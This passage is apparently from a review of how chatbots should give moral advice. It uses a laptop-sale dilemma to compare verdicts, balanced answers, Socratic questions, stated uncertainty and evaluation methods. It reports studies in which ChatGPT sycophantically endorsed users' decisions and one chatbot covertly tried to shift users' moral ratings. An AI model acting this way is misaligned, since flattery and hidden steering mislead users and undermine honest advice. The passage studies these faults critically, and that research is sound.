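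The aim is to give users the facts and the considerations they overlooked while leaving the judging to them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give the example of letting a friend know that it is raining, either by saying so or by pointing out of the window so the friend can look. They call an adviser that tells people what to do an "authority machine" and one that gets them to look for themselves an "inspiration machine". An inspiration machine can still make assertions, as long as users treat them as claims to test.

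That condition is hard to meet, because a designer controls what the chatbot writes but not how people read it. In the third laptop study by Landes, Francis and Everett, the recommendation influenced people about as much without reasons as with them, so adding reasons to an answer doesn't ensure that anyone uses them.

### One answer in three forms

A chatbot could answer the laptop seller with a verdict:

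> I would sell the laptop to your uncle. You agreed a price, he may be relying on it, and $100 is not enough to justify going back on your word. If you badly need the money, you could tell him about the other offer and ask whether he minds.

It could set out the reasons on each side:

> You have reason to keep the deal because you gave your word, your uncle may have stopped looking for another laptop, and he may trust you less if you back out. You also have reason to take the $300, because the extra money may matter to you and he may be able to find a similar laptop for the same price. Someone who thinks people should keep promises even when they lose money by keeping them would keep the deal, while someone who looks only at results would ask which of you needs the $100 more.

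Or it could ask questions:

> Has your uncle made any plans that depend on the laptop? What would you do with the extra $100? If he had promised to sell you something and then got a better offer, what would you want him to do? Could you tell him about the offer before you decide?

The chatbot's verdict takes seconds to read and is probably right. But it also makes it easiest for the seller to stop thinking, and if the chatbot has misjudged the case, the seller has few reasons of their own to weigh against the verdict.

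The balanced answer may include something the seller had missed, such as the fact that the uncle has stopped looking. But it doesn't show how much each reason matters, so a seller who wanted help deciding may have more reasons to consider but still be undecided. Someone who wants an excuse can also pick one from the list.

Only the questions draw on what the seller knows and the chatbot doesn't. They take the most effort to answer, and they are less neutral than they look. Three of the four direct attention to the uncle, and the one about swapping places brings in the moral principle that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. A different set could favour the seller's own interests: "Do you often put other people's interests before your own? Would your uncle want you to lose $100 for his sake?" Neither set recommends an option, but a seller could guess which one each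 favours.

### Advisers that ask questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed an adviser that works mainly by asking questions, as Socrates did. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* describes this adviser as asking relevant questions, providing information and revealing flaws in the user's arguments, without committing to any ethical theory. The adviser is meant to help people develop their own values and reasoning.

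Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* describes a later version, SocrAI, which continually questions users to test their beliefs against empirical, conceptual, logical and ethical standards. In the laptop example, it might ask whether the uncle has already got rid of his old computer (an empirical question), whether the seller made a promise or only discussed a price (a conceptual one), or whether the seller would accept the same excuse from the uncle (a logical one).

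The ethical standard is harder to apply neutrally. *AI Moral Enhancement* notes that checking whether a judgment is ethically plausible seems to involve substantive moral content, even though Lara and Deckers present the check as neutral. If the seller says that promises to relatives don't count, the assistant must either leave this unchallenged or treat it as implausible, and the second option means taking a side.

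*Beyond argumentation* reports a large test of how questioning affects people's judgments, though in politics rather than personal ethics. Its two preregistered experiments had 5,000 participants and covered contentious US policy issues. In one, an AI prompted people to state the arguments for their position. Extreme positions on gun regulation based on mental health became more moderate after this dialogue than after reflective writing, AI help with managing emotions, or AI grammar correction. The comparison with reflective writing is the most useful because it suggests that the dialogue added something to thinking alone.

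A more moderate view isn't always better, however. Someone completely opposed to slavery, for example, should stay that way. The Socratic AI also had no recommendation to make, so the result doesn't show that questioning helps people resist bad advice.

Questions can also fail by steering people toward an answer. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give the example "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?", which is a moral claim phrased as a question. A developer that checked only user satisfaction could unknowingly release a chatbot that applies this kind of pressure. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants found two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, although one was neutral and the other was secretly trying to change their moral ratings.

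People must also think a chatbot's questions are worth answering. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai imagine a researcher whose colleague always jokes about her statistics. She laughs when he asks whether she ran the right tests, but goes back and checks when a statistics expert asks the same thing. The chatbot needs enough standing for people to take its questions seriously, but not so much that they try to guess the expected answer. Even then, someone in a hurry may ask another chatbot for a verdict.

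### Setting out several moral views

Presenting several views should make gaps in the reasoning easier to see and keep people from relying on a single recommendation. In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that ChatGPT's contradictory advice on trolley dilemmas swayed people. They suggested that chatbots should ideally decline to take a moral stance and give arguments on both sides with a caveat. But they noted that everyday dilemmas are varied and subtle, so a chatbot may not recognise one.

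The evidence on judgments is indirect. Disagreement may make people read more closely, since participants in Wolff's dissertation who received conflicting advice from a human and an AI relied on the content of the advice. But hearing two advisers disagree is different from hearing one adviser report a disagreement. Seeing several views side by side may also make omissions easier to spot, as it probably did for the raters who compared lists for Kilov and colleagues.

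The writer of a balanced answer still chooses which views to include, how strongly to state them and which to put last. An answer with one paragraph for the uncle and one for the stranger's $300 implies the two cases are about equally strong, which may be false.

Giving both sides does the most harm when an act is plainly wrong. Suppose the seller asks whether to tell the uncle, falsely, that the laptop was stolen. A chatbot that always gives both sides might reply that some people value honesty while others prefer to spare a relative's feelings. A good adviser would point out that the lie would actually save the seller from admitting to a broken promise, and would advise against it. The balanced answer is evasive, and it gives a tempted seller the impression that lying is a respectable option.

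A chatbot could give a firm answer on clear cases and several views on contested ones, but it would have to decide which cases are clear. That is itself a moral judgment, and developers can't design a chatbot that avoids it. They can at least be open about it by publishing examples of questions they want the chatbot to answer firmly.

### Asking for a decision first

Another remedy is to have the chatbot give its view only after the user has reached a decision and given a reason for it. The user then has something to compare the advice with and gets some of the practice that moral skill may depend on.

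People can still be swayed by advice after making their own decision. In two of the laptop studies and in Wolff's last study, participants judged the dilemma before reading the advice, and some still changed their answers.

It is uncertain whether deciding before reading the advice reduces its influence, because none of these studies included a group that read the same advice without deciding first. A comparison of the first two studies by Landes, Francis and Everett gives no evidence that it does. The gap between the effects of altruistic and egoistic advice was larger in the second study, where people had judged beforehand (24 to 29 points), than in the first, where they had not (13 to 15). This doesn't show that deciding first increases the influence, since the second study used only two dilemmas, which the researchers had picked because advice affected people's judgments of them.

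People can also become attached to their first decision. A seller who has typed "I'm taking the $300, because my uncle can afford another laptop" may read everything afterwards as an attack on that view. A sycophantic chatbot may also simply endorse the decision it is told about, as ChatGPT usually did in the donation conversations that Maier and colleagues studied. Users could avoid this by writing the decision down privately and asking the chatbot a neutral question.

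### Stating uncertainty

A statement of uncertainty helps most when it is specific about what is uncertain. "I don't know whether your uncle has made plans" identifies something the seller can find out. "People disagree about how much you should give up to keep a promise like this" shows that more facts won't settle the question. "I'm only an AI and may be wrong" could follow any answer, so it doesn't help the seller tell a weak answer from a strong one.

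Gaertig and Simmons found that participants didn't mind hearing that an outcome was uncertain, which should somewhat reassure developers who fear losing users by admitting doubt. But those studies mainly measured how people rated and chose between advisers, so they don't show whether admitting doubt makes people examine a moral argument more carefully.

A chatbot could estimate its uncertainty by answering the same question many times and reporting how often its verdict changed. When Pfeffer and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o about pulling the lever in the trolley problem, its answers were split, so reporting this would have warned users not to rely on a single reply. But a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Because o1-mini nearly always said yes, this method would have made it look almost certain about a question on which thoughtful people disagree.

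### Teaching users about the faults

Krügel and his co-authors thought the best remedy was to improve users' digital literacy, for example by teaching them to ask a chatbot for alternative arguments. Dolan reports that models can lean towards inaction or towards the word "no", so users could also learn to ask the question the other way round in a new conversation. To guard against flattery, the seller could describe the dispute from the uncle's side, or as one between two strangers.

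General warnings will probably be less effective. In the second laptop study, AdviceAI's nonsense was a very vivid demonstration of a chatbot's faults. It lowered people's trust but did not make the final recommendation less persuasive.

Specific checks might work better because they change what the user reads, not only how the user feels about the source. But asking twice takes longer, faults vary from one model to the next, and a seller who wants permission to do something can pick whichever alternative argument supports it.

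Developers could also convey a chatbot's limits through its design. Liew and colleagues want to keep users from overestimating its moral competence. In their survey, people who saw LLMs as more human-like or lifelike also saw them as more autonomous, and those who saw them as more autonomous thought them more moral. People might therefore grant less moral authority to a chatbot with a plainer, less human manner. But respondents gave their impressions of imagined advice, and when Cheng and colleagues made a chatbot's tone more machine-like, the change had no detectable effect on people's judgments.

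### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. The Model Spec tells models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, to describe the significant views fairly where people disagree, and not to be sycophantic. The January 2026 version of the constitution asks Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and to be wary of promoting its own views. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

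The constitution also warns against deliberate vagueness, so it doesn't let Claude avoid every hard question by giving a balanced answer. It accepts some reliance on Claude if users would endorse that reliance on reflection. A seller who wants a quick opinion about a laptop might well endorse it, but someone who has stopped making any moral decisions alone might not. A model can't easily tell from one message which kind of user sent it.

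Published rules show what a developer intends, but a model may not follow them. The donation conversations are one reason to doubt that the rule against sycophancy is followed, although affirming a plan to keep part of a lottery prize isn't necessarily flattery. *Who's in Charge?* can't show whether Claude follows the January constitution, because it examined earlier conversations and the researchers were looking for harm rather than checking compliance.

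A direct check would present a model with the same dilemma from users with opposite leanings and see whether its verdict changes to match theirs. It would also include plainly wrong proposals, such as the lie about the theft, because a model that never takes a side would pass a test that only measured neutrality.

### Evaluating the reasoning as well as the verdict

These remedies work only if the model has something worthwhile to contribute, but many evaluations check only whether its verdicts match people's. Kilov and colleagues compare this to testing a system's maths ability by asking it to predict how people answer maths questions. A perfect predictor would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. A model that predicts people's moral verdicts may likewise reproduce their moral errors.

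They propose scoring each of their five tasks separately, from identifying what matters to recognising missing information. Separate scores would also help a developer choose a form of answer, because each form depends on different skills. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat ordinary people at spotting missing information in the messier cases but did worse at identifying and weighing what mattered, so it would have been better suited to asking users questions than to giving them judgments.

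The method's designers acknowledge flaws in it. Each task built on the one before, so a model that overlooked the uncle's new job would then weigh an incomplete list. The designers suggest giving every model the same starting material at each stage. They also suggest having LLMs reword human answers, or people reword LLM answers, so that raters don't reward a writing style.

Even a perfect score on all five tasks wouldn't show whether users think about the answer or simply follow it. To find out, a developer could give people a mixture of sound and deliberately faulty advice in each of the three forms and count how often they accept it. In a made-up example, people might accept 80% of the sound advice and 60% of the faulty advice when it comes as verdicts, but 70% and 30% when questions lead up to it. They would follow the questioning adviser less often and might like it less, but they would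 be much better at telling its sound advice from its faulty advice.
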